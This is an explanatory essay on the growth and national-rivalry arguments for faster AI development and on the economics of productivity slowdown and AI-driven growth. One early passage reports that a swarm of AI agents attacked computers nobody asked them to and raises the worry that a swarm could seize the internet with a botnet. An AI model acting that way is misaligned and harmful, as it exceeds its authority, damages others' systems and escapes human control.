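# Slow Growth and National Rivalry as Reasons to Build AI Faster

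## What are the two arguments for building AI faster?

People who want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) quickly usually give one of two reasons. The growth argument is that innovation and productivity have grown slowly for about half a century, and AI might speed up both. The rivalry argument is that a rival state, usually China for Americans and the United States for the Chinese, might build the most powerful systems first and keep the advantage for a long time, so slowing down is too risky for either country.

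People use both arguments to answer worries about safety and justify going fast despite the danger. Building a useful technology at an ordinary speed needs no special argument. By September 2026 even the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three of the companies setting the pace, were saying that development needed to slow, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported.

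### The basic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the staff of a bakery put in 100 hours a week and bake 2,000 loaves, their labour productivity is 20 loaves an hour. A second oven might raise that figure, and so might a better way of organising the work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a measure of technology and efficiency. If the same bakers, with the same oven and the same hours, find a better order for their tasks and turn out 2,200 loaves, TFP has risen by a tenth. For a whole economy the textbook formula is

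Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked and α is capital's share of income, roughly a third. A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly, so economists work it out from the rest. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3% a year and hours by 1%. Labour productivity then grows by about 2% a year. Extra capital per hour accounts for about 0.7 points of that, and the other 1.3 points are growth in TFP. New technology turns up in this remainder, along with better management and whatever the statisticians failed to measure.

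Research productivity is the rate of technical progress per unit of research effort. If a laboratory needs twice as many chemists as before to find the same number of drugs each year, its research productivity has halved.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable in 2026. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual work, such as chemistry, programming and military planning, so a program that can only beat grandmasters at chess does not qualify. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that developers would produce superintelligence within a year, in an interview discussed in Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

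Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

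A race is a competition in which each side gains by finishing first and can move faster by taking less care. Two drug companies seeking the same patent are in a race if either could save a year by skipping a safety trial. AI companies face a similar temptation. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week one of them holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

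### The growth argument

The growth argument has three premises:

1. Innovation has slowed, because new ideas cost more to find than they once did.
2. AI can do the work that finds ideas and puts them to use.
3. The gain from getting that help sooner outweighs the danger that haste adds.

The conclusion is that developers should build AI faster.

In the premise about innovation, the slowdown is better established than its cause. James Pethokoukis (2023) writes in *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* that American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter century after the Second World War, then slowed abruptly in 1973. He cites the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that incomes in 2013 would have been 58% higher if the earlier pace had lasted until then. It is much less clear why productivity slowed. Ideas may indeed have become harder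 to find; the Oxford researcher Carl Benedikt Frey, in a talk reported by DLD News, said that keeping computer chips improving at their customary rate takes 17 times as many engineers as it did in 1982. But Pethokoukis also lists the oil shock of the 1970s, heavy regulation, too little adventurous research and a general aversion to risk. The remedy depends on the cause. If regulation did most of the harm, a government could repeal it without AI, and if the government left it in place, the ideas that AI produced would be subject to the same rules.

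AI might turn out to be good at finding ideas or at applying them, but not both. Frey separates technologies that automate existing work from those that make something new possible. His examples are the automatic lift, which replaced lift operators, and the telescope, which opened up new areas of science. He credits twentieth-century growth to the second kind, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine.

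In a case for building AI faster, the premise about gain and danger has to compare what people gain by having AI some years earlier with the extra risk of hurrying. Comparing all the benefits of AI with all its dangers helps to decide whether to build it at all. A person may expect enormous benefits and still think that most of them would still come after a delay.

One influential version of the comparison comes from Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI), reconstructs his reasoning. In this reconstruction, Thiel argues that people fight over limited resources when there is no growth, and that AI is the only source of technological growth in sight, so society should accept somewhat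 more risk from new technology in exchange for growth. He also plays down the danger of AI, partly because he thinks AI will not be very transformative. That belief is in tension with his argument for growth, since a technology too weak to do great harm may also be too weak to raise the growth of a whole economy.

### The rivalry argument

The rivalry argument has four premises:

1. The first state to build very powerful AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
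2. The rival will not stop if we do.
3. Slowing down would cost us the lead.
4. The rival's lead would be worse than the danger of haste.

The conclusion is that we should not slow down.

"We" and "the rival" can be any two countries. An official in Beijing can make the same argument with the United States as the rival, and once both governments reason this way, each gives the other new evidence that its rival will not stop.

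American speakers tend to state one or two of these premises and leave the rest unspoken. President Donald Trump made the claim about advantage most briefly: "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz applied it to culture, predicting at a conference that the values of the winning nation "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. The podcaster Joe Rogan made the claim about the rival's behaviour in a conversation with Thiel, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He said China would go "full-steam ahead", so the United States would have to do the same. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, gave a reason why a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable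 to China Winning* reports that he told an interviewer one of the two countries would be dominant and "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Amodei has voiced a similar fear. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and described its government as autocratic and running a high-tech surveillance state.

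Speakers often conflate two of the claims, that the rival will not stop and that slowing down would lose the lead. The first can be true when the second is false, because a state that is far enough ahead can slow down for a while and still be ahead, even if its rival never pauses. Much therefore depends on how far ahead the state is, and in what.

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, how large it has to be and how long it would last. He also asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. This is a difficulty for the rivalry argument, and Thiel's position has a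 similar one. The more powerful AI is, the more a state gains by having it first, and the more dangerous it is to build it carelessly. A defender of the rivalry argument has to assume that AI will be powerful enough to decide the contest between states and that the winner will still be able to control it.

The rivalry argument also has a more modest conclusion than the growth argument. Someone who cares only about staying ahead has no reason to go faster than that requires. If haste is dangerous, that person should prefer both sides slowing down together to both speeding up.

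### Where the two ideas came from

In 2011, the economist Tyler Cowen brought the idea of a long stagnation to a wide public with *The Great Stagnation*. He argued that the American economy had lived on "low-hanging fruit" since the seventeenth century: free land, immigrant labour and powerful new technologies. Over the previous forty years these had begun to run out, and the country had reached a technological plateau. He cited the economist Charles I. Jones's finding that 80% of growth between 1950 and 1993 came from ideas already discovered, in a way that would be hard to repeat. David Henderson answered in the Cato Institute's *Book Review* that nobody can know what future discoveries will bring, and that official statistics miss much of what people gain from the internet.

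Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) is the fullest historical case for pessimism about growth. Gordon argued that the century after 1870 was exceptional because electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. He did not expect computers or AI to match them. His work therefore supports the premise that innovation has slowed, but it counts against the idea that AI will reverse the slowdown.

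Thiel turned the diagnosis into a rallying cry for technologists. Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies* quotes his 2011 essay in National Review, where he wrote that technological progress had "fallen short in many domains" of the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s. *No Death, No Taxes*, the New Yorker's profile of him, repeats the famous complaint that opened his investment firm's manifesto: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", the length of a message on Twitter. In a June 2025 New York Times interview, quoted at length in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he still believed that progress had slowed since about 1970 nearly everywhere outside computing, and he called AI "the only thing we have". Yet he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet, which he estimated had added perhaps a percentage point a year to economic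 growth for ten or fifteen years, and he was not sure that this would be enough to end the stagnation.

The rivalry argument is older than AI. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Harry Truman announced that the United States would develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Several of the government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, had recommended against it. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did, which is nearly the same claim now made about rivals in AI. The Cold War also showed how badly a state can misjudge a rival's position. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead.

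China replaced the Soviet Union as the rival in this argument during the 2010s. In July 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Americans who favour building AI faster have cited it ever since as proof of China's intent. The plan is good evidence that China means to compete, but because it sets a target for a national industry, it is weaker evidence that China would keep working towards superintelligence if the United States held back.

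### How speakers combine the arguments, and why each can stand alone

In American politics, the two arguments often appear in the same speech. Michael Kratsios (2025) made both in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, speaking as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He said that "Progress has slowed" and that "Stagnation was a choice", and he blamed the stagnation largely on regulation. Later, discussing China, he called for strict export controls because it was time to "stop helping a rival catch up with us in this race".

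His report to the president fifteen months later, in *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), gives both motives in one sentence: "evidence of scientific slowdown and serious competition from abroad should spur us to experiment". Kratsios observes that China's research spending, adjusted for prices, has by some measures caught up with America's, whereas the Soviet economy was appreciably smaller than the American one. His remedies include a programme that would use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. But much of the report concerns grants, paperwork and careers, and he warns that outdated institutions will slow down even the most capable models.

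Bret Swanson (2026) uses the same two arguments against safety regulation in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He warns that a bureaucratic preoccupation with safety could endanger "tens of trillions in long-term gains", and that China "has nearly caught up".

The two arguments are independent, so different events would weaken them. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, and each could verify that the other was complying, the rivalry argument would lose its premise that the rival will not stop. The growth argument would be unaffected, because its supporters think delay postpones cures and higher incomes, which would be true even in a world with only one country. If productivity recovered for reasons unrelated to AI, the growth argument would lose much of its urgency, but the military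 concerns behind the rivalry argument would remain.

Karp once made the rivalry argument without appealing to growth. In an interview with Ben Wright (2023), in *The leading light in Kyiv's fight against war crimes*, he said that in a world where the West had no adversaries he would be "the first person arguing for a pause". Thiel has come close to making the growth argument without rivalry. In his conversation with Rogan he stood by the stagnation thesis, but suggested that China's Communist Party was so intent on keeping control that it might slow AI down, and that China was possibly "not even in the running". He called this very speculative, and he still saw a military contest with China, for instance in drones.

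A person can also accept most of the premises and reject both conclusions. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he does not want authoritarian governments to have the technology to themselves. Yet in September 2026 he called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and that developers who coordinated could take that time without giving up America's lead.

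## Has innovation really slowed down?

### The productivity record since 1950

Labour productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s in both the United States and western Europe, though the slowdowns happened at different times and partly for different reasons. The figures below are approximate yearly averages. The American figures cover businesses outside farming, and the European figures cover whole economies.

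| Period | United States | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1995–2005 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2005–2019 | 1.5% | under 1% |

Output per hour doubles in 26 years if it grows 2.7% a year, and in 47 years if it grows 1.5%. American productivity growth recovered for about a decade from 1995, while companies were learning to use computers and the internet, and then slowed again. Europe had no such recovery. Its very fast growth after the Second World War came partly from rebuilding and from adopting methods that American firms already used. Europe could make those gains only once, so part of its slowdown has little to do with the supply of new ideas.

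The American slowdown is starkest in manufacturing. Output per hour in American factories grew by about 3.5% a year between 1987 and 2007 and hardly at all between 2010 and 2022, although manufacturers still do most of the country's private research and development (R&D). Lashkari and Pearce (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, do not attribute the slowdown to less effort to innovate.

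Robert Gordon bases his case for pessimism on total factor productivity, which he estimated grew about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1% during the computer boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. He argues that some gains could happen only once. Travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly become faster since. Gordon also lists "headwinds", such as an ageing population, stalled schooling levels, inequality and public debt, which would hold back most people's incomes even if innovation were as strong as ever.

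Tyler Cowen relied more on family incomes. The median American family's income, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by only 22% over the next 31 years. This is weaker evidence about innovation than Gordon's, because median income also depends on how the gains from growth are distributed. Cowen was also more hopeful than Gordon. He predicted in his book's subtitle that America would "(eventually) feel better", so a technology that ended the stagnation would fit his account but surprise Gordon.

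### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Whether research itself has become less productive is a separate question, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gave the answer that most later work either builds on or disputes. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by what a scientist earns. An industry that spends $20 million a year when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does an industry that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by this number, so, like TFP, it is calculated from other figures instead of measured directly.

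Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, or roughly 35% growth a year. But keeping up that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. In farming, the yields of major American crops rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life that new treatments saved with the number of clinical trials or scientific articles, and found that the same amount of research brought smaller and smaller gains.

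One objection is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. For example, breeding faster horses may have become hopeless just as somebody invented the car. Clancy's review *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, which shares its title with the original article, points out that this objection applies less to the medical figures, because they cover successive waves of treatment from antibiotics to gene therapy. It also applies less to the figures for companies, because a firm seeking profit can abandon an old technology for a new one. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 10% a year among publicly traded firms and 8% a year among firms in census data.

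Estimates for other countries raise doubts about what these company figures measure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that, by the same kind of calculation, research productivity falls by 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China. At China's rate, it would halve every three years. Chinese and German firms can draw on much the same stock of world science, so it is hard to see why ideas would run out more than four times as fast in China. The calculation probably also reflects changes in markets, subsidies and competition.

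For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. The conclusion of the 2020 article, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The rate of decline is therefore

ln 2 ÷ 13 = 0.693 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3% a year, compounded continuously. Since growth is research productivity multiplied by researchers, the number of researchers has to rise by 5.3% a year just to keep growth constant. A country with one million effective researchers would need two million after 13 years, four million after 26 and more than 14 million after 50.

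Much of the dispute over this result is about whether to measure progress in percentages or in absolute amounts. Clancy illustrates it with a simplified history of American maize. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to near 150. The yearly gain therefore fell from 1.5% to 1% of the yield. Under the 2020 article's definition, research productivity fell by a third, but it did not fall if measured in bushels.

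Economists measure growth in percentages because incomes in rich countries have grown by a roughly constant percentage for a century and a half, and they want to know what it takes to sustain that rate. But this choice affects how alarming the result looks. If an economy gains the same amount every year, its growth rate falls even though it is still getting richer.

Clancy also looks at science, where most measures suggest a slowdown. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to half. The share of citations going to recent papers has also fallen. The number of distinct phrases in the titles of a fixed-size sample of papers, a rough count of the concepts scientists are working on, has fallen since 2005. Each measure has flaws, and the Nobel trend may just reflect a longer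 queue of deserving work, but Clancy finds few exceptions to the pattern that constant percentage progress takes more and more research.

### What happens when there are fewer researchers

For a long time the United States simply hired more researchers. It had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in R&D in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%.

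Charles Jones, one of the co-authors of the 2020 article, had worked out the consequences in the 1990s. In his model the growth rate of technology is

g = δ × S × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, as the economist Paul Romer had assumed in 1990. If β is positive, g stays constant only when S grows as fast as A^β, that is, at β times g. Long-run growth is therefore the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. The 2020 estimate of β for the American economy is about 3, so if the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, TFP would grow by only about a third of a percent.

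Jones extended this argument to a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose a million researchers are at work today and their number falls by 1% a year. All the research that they and their successors will ever do then adds up to about 100 million researcher-years (one million divided by 0.01). A finite amount of research produces a finite amount of new technology, so progress slows towards zero and living standards level off while the population dwindles. This would happen even if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0).

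The premise is realistic for much of the world, since women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average. But the process would take generations, and for decades countries can offset it by training a larger share of their people as researchers. It also cannot explain why productivity growth slowed in 1973 or 2005, when the number of researchers was still growing.

### Harder ideas do not have to mean slower growth

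*Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, distinguishes "ideas are harder to find" from "growth has slowed," which people making the growth argument often treat as the same fact. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows only when the effort to find them fails to keep up. Jones himself used the model to explain why American incomes had grown so steadily for 150 years. In his account, research effort grew fast enough to make up for research getting harder.

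The essay also points out that growth accelerated over thousands of years. If running out of easy ideas were the only force at work, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, when nearly everything remained to be discovered. A good explanation of the recent slowdown therefore has to identify something that changed in the mid-twentieth century. The rate at which ideas get harder to find may have increased, or societies may have become worse at finding or using them.

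### Is the obstacle somewhere other than research?

Bloom and his co-authors inferred the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that held growth back would have looked like a shortage of ideas. A 2025 essay in Asterisk magazine gives the example of plant breeders who produce better seeds every year while farmers, unsure of the risk, don't buy them. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

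Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to tell the two possibilities apart in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They matched American patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately whether research still led to patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

The number of patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation, rose by about half. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% tended to obtain about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the 2010s. Because firms might have been patenting less important inventions, Fort and her co-authors also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both were higher per dollar of R&D at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the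 personal computer and internet boom and then fell back. Earlier researchers had found a decline partly because they studied publicly traded companies and manufacturers. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. At the start of the period, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But Fort and colleagues found that the growth not explained by a firm's patents, size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, whether or not firms had many new ideas of their own. One possible reason is that firms now learn less from one another's inventions.

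These results weaken the case that a shortage of ideas caused the slowdown, but they do not refute the 2020 article. Many ideas never become patents, and the correlations do not prove that patents caused the growth. Fort and her co-authors also measure research productivity mainly as patents per dollar, whereas the earlier definition uses percentage growth per researcher. If a country has 1,000 patents and its researchers add 50 a year, the stock grows by 5%. Once the stock reaches 2,000, the same 50 patents a year raise it by only 2.5%. Research would then be equally productive by the first definition but half as productive by the second. Fort and her co-authors reply that the growth rate of the national stock of patents rose over the period, with large swings.

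Other work on companies also suggests that the problem lies outside the laboratory. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that TFP had become much more responsive to research spending. The essay in Asterisk blames markets. It cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity had grown as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who traced most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms that no longer catch up with the leaders. Nobody has established why they stopped catching up. Dominant companies may be keeping rivals out, regulation may favour existing firms, or investors may have become worse at spotting promising ones.

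There is therefore good evidence that steady percentage growth takes ever more research, but much weaker evidence that this caused the productivity slowdown after 1973.

### Could the slowdown be an error of measurement?

Some economists suspect that productivity has grown faster than the statistics show. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, mostly counts what people pay for, so it largely leaves out free online maps and video calls. Statisticians also struggle to tell how much of a price increase reflects better quality, especially in services such as health care. American companies that design products at home and make them abroad may also book their profits abroad, which lowers measured US output.

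Measurement errors can explain a slowdown, however, only if they have grown. Official figures also missed much of what people gained from antibiotics, air conditioning and television in the years of fast growth. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated in 2017 that the American economy would have produced nearly $3 trillion more in 2015 if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. Most estimates of the unmeasured value of the internet and related technologies were far smaller. He also found that productivity growth had slowed across rich countries regardless of how much information technology they made or used. Measurement error probably makes the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

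TFP is also a flawed measure of technology because it can fall when technology has not changed. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes much of the American decline since 2000 to causes such as richer consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often to where they would be most productive. Faster invention would not reverse either trend.

### What each diagnosis implies for AI

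AI helps most if researchers are the scarce input. Developers can run many copies of a program that does research, so the effective number of researchers could grow by far more than 5.3% a year, and birth rates would no longer limit it. How much economic growth would follow depends on what else research and production need. But if too few researchers are the cause of slow growth, building AI faster would at least address that cause, and Jones's result about shrinking populations is a reason to do so that will become stronger over time.

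If the obstacle is putting ideas to use, adding researchers helps less. Goldschlag and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, apply the firm-level findings (Goldschlag is one of Fort's co-authors) to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses". They note that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth stayed weak. The likely obstacles they name include the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour force, which reduces the number of start-ups, and established companies that use political connections to hold off competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise expects AI to speed up science but thinks institutions and consumer demand will limit how much of the extra knowledge turns into economic output.

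AI might also reduce some of these obstacles without making new discoveries. A small manufacturer that cannot afford consultants could use a model to learn what the leading firms in its industry already know, which would help if slow adoption is the problem. But the leading firms could extend their advantage if they get the best models first. Regulation is harder for AI to overcome. If a drug needs years of trials before doctors can prescribe it, a laboratory that finds ten times as many candidates will mostly lengthen the queue for trials, unless the trials become faster.

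These differences affect how much growth would be lost by delaying AI. If a shortage of researchers is holding back the whole economy, every year without artificial researchers postpones a great deal of progress. If firms are slow to adopt existing ideas, a slower AI programme would sacrifice less growth, and governments could recover some of the lost growth in the meantime by making it easier for new firms to challenge old ones.

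## How could AI raise growth, and by how much?

AI could raise economic growth by making existing work cheaper, by doing research, or by replacing human labour almost everywhere. Forecasts range from about 1% of extra GDP after ten years to growth of 45% a year, largely because economists disagree about which of these things AI will do. The low forecast means that an economy that would have produced $100 after ten years produces $101 instead. The high one is an annual rate, at which output doubles in under two years and then keeps doubling.

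### Cheaper tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024. He divides the economy into tasks and multiplies two numbers:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task accounts for 10% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can make the same things with 2% fewer resources. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. It works well for small savings but badly for very large ones, because when a task becomes nearly free, people buy different things and firms reorganise their work.

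For the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from a study in which researchers judged that AI could affect about 20% of American work, weighted by wages. He then used a study of computer vision to estimate that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of experiments in which office writers and customer-service staff used AI, and arrived at 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The estimate is then

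0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms would also invest more.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of them and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade, ten times the original estimate. The same formula gives 7% if, for example, AI affects 30% of tasks and makes them 24% cheaper. The experiments behind the 27% figure tested chatbots that helped people with short tasks. An agent that can finish a day's programming by itself affects more tasks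 and saves more on each one, so the original estimate is best read as a forecast of what the AI of 2023 would have done without much further improvement.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that Acemoglu claimed to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but set aside the most important ones, above all AI's use in research. It suggests that if more scientific fields could make progress by spending on computing, that alone might double the rate of productivity growth.

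### AI that does research

Making a task cheaper raises output once, but a faster supply of new ideas could raise growth for as long as it lasted. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended Charles Jones's model of research to include machines:

new ideas per year = A^φ × F(B × K, C × S)

A and S are still technology and the number of human researchers, and K is the stock of machines. F combines the research tasks that machines do with those that only people can do. B and C depend on the share of research tasks that machines have taken over. C rises as machines take over more, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It equals 1 − β, with β from Jones's earlier model, so the estimate that β is about 3 corresponds to a φ of about −2.

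The model assumes that research needs every one of its tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices at lightning speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Once machines are plentiful, progress therefore depends on the human part, C × S, and the long-run growth rate of technology is

g = (growth rate of C + growth rate of S) ÷ (1 − φ)

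Suppose φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Automation then has to raise C by 5% a year for 2% growth, and by 29% a year for 10% growth. AI researchers can therefore offset falling research productivity, but a good deal of automation is needed just to maintain the current growth rate.

Matt Clancy made this point without equations in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu. In his example, machines might take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. If research also gets 1% harder each year, the two changes cancel out and growth stays steady. Clancy thinks something like this happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over a great deal of work and American growth stayed near 2%. In his view, growth can take off only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every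 task.

If machines do every research task, the equation becomes

new ideas per year = K × A^φ

The number of human researchers now no longer limits growth. More output pays for more machines, the machines find more ideas, and the ideas raise output again. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is above zero, growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite on a definite date, which they call a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so this means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

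But the estimate of φ is well below zero. At −2, if people still have to make all the goods, growth eventually slows even with fully automated research, because the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the economy can add machines. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas fully automating production would.

Researchers disagree about the value of φ. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) cite Klüppel and Knott, who put it slightly above 1, which would mean that existing knowledge makes discovery easier. Almeida and his co-authors ran their own simulations and concluded that a growth explosion was not imminent, because it required unlikely combinations of values. They described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual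 work a person can, as science fiction, so their conclusion applies to AI that helps human researchers and much less to AI that replaces them.

The strongest recent argument that automating research could raise growth relies on advances in several fields speeding one another up. Better AI software can design better chips, for example, and better chips can run more automated researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes in their model if these two feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines took over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity followed within six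 years.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each feedback loop is to keep accelerating without the others: about 50% for better AI software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These estimates are judgements that rest on mathematical work by two of the economists behind the six-year simulation, so they do not independently confirm the simulation's results.

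A huge number of AI researchers may not be able to work in parallel. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million researchers may be hardly faster than a hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models ignore this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Its author still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but possibly a later one. Aghion and colleagues raise a different problem. AI might master everything known in a field, which no human researcher can do, but it could not increase the number of discoveries left to make.

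### AI that replaces nearly all labour

Economists were studying much stronger AI long before chatbots existed. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines gradually become able to do every job. At first they do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because the machines make the remaining human workers more productive. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

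*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarizes an example from Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve. Workers could become poorer even as the economy grew this fast, unless they owned some of the machines or received a share of the income from them. Trammell and Korinek are less definite and find that wages could rise or fall. Faster growth would therefore not necessarily bring the higher living standards promised in the growth argument.

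Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries, and give three reasons to expect it. One is that labour would become something people can manufacture. At present, investment can double the number of factories but not the number of workers. If AI can replace workers, investment can double everything that production needs, including the effort that goes into research. They write output as

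Y = A × K^b

where K now includes machines that do the work of people. Suppose the economy doubles K and also doubles its research effort. If b is 1, the extra machines alone double output, because the economy can build an exact copy of every workplace. Using the 2020 estimates by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, the extra research eventually raises A by about 25%. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold when inputs only double. The surplus pays for still more machines and research, and growth accelerates. This works as long as b is above 0.68, so it does not require a perfect copy of every workplace.

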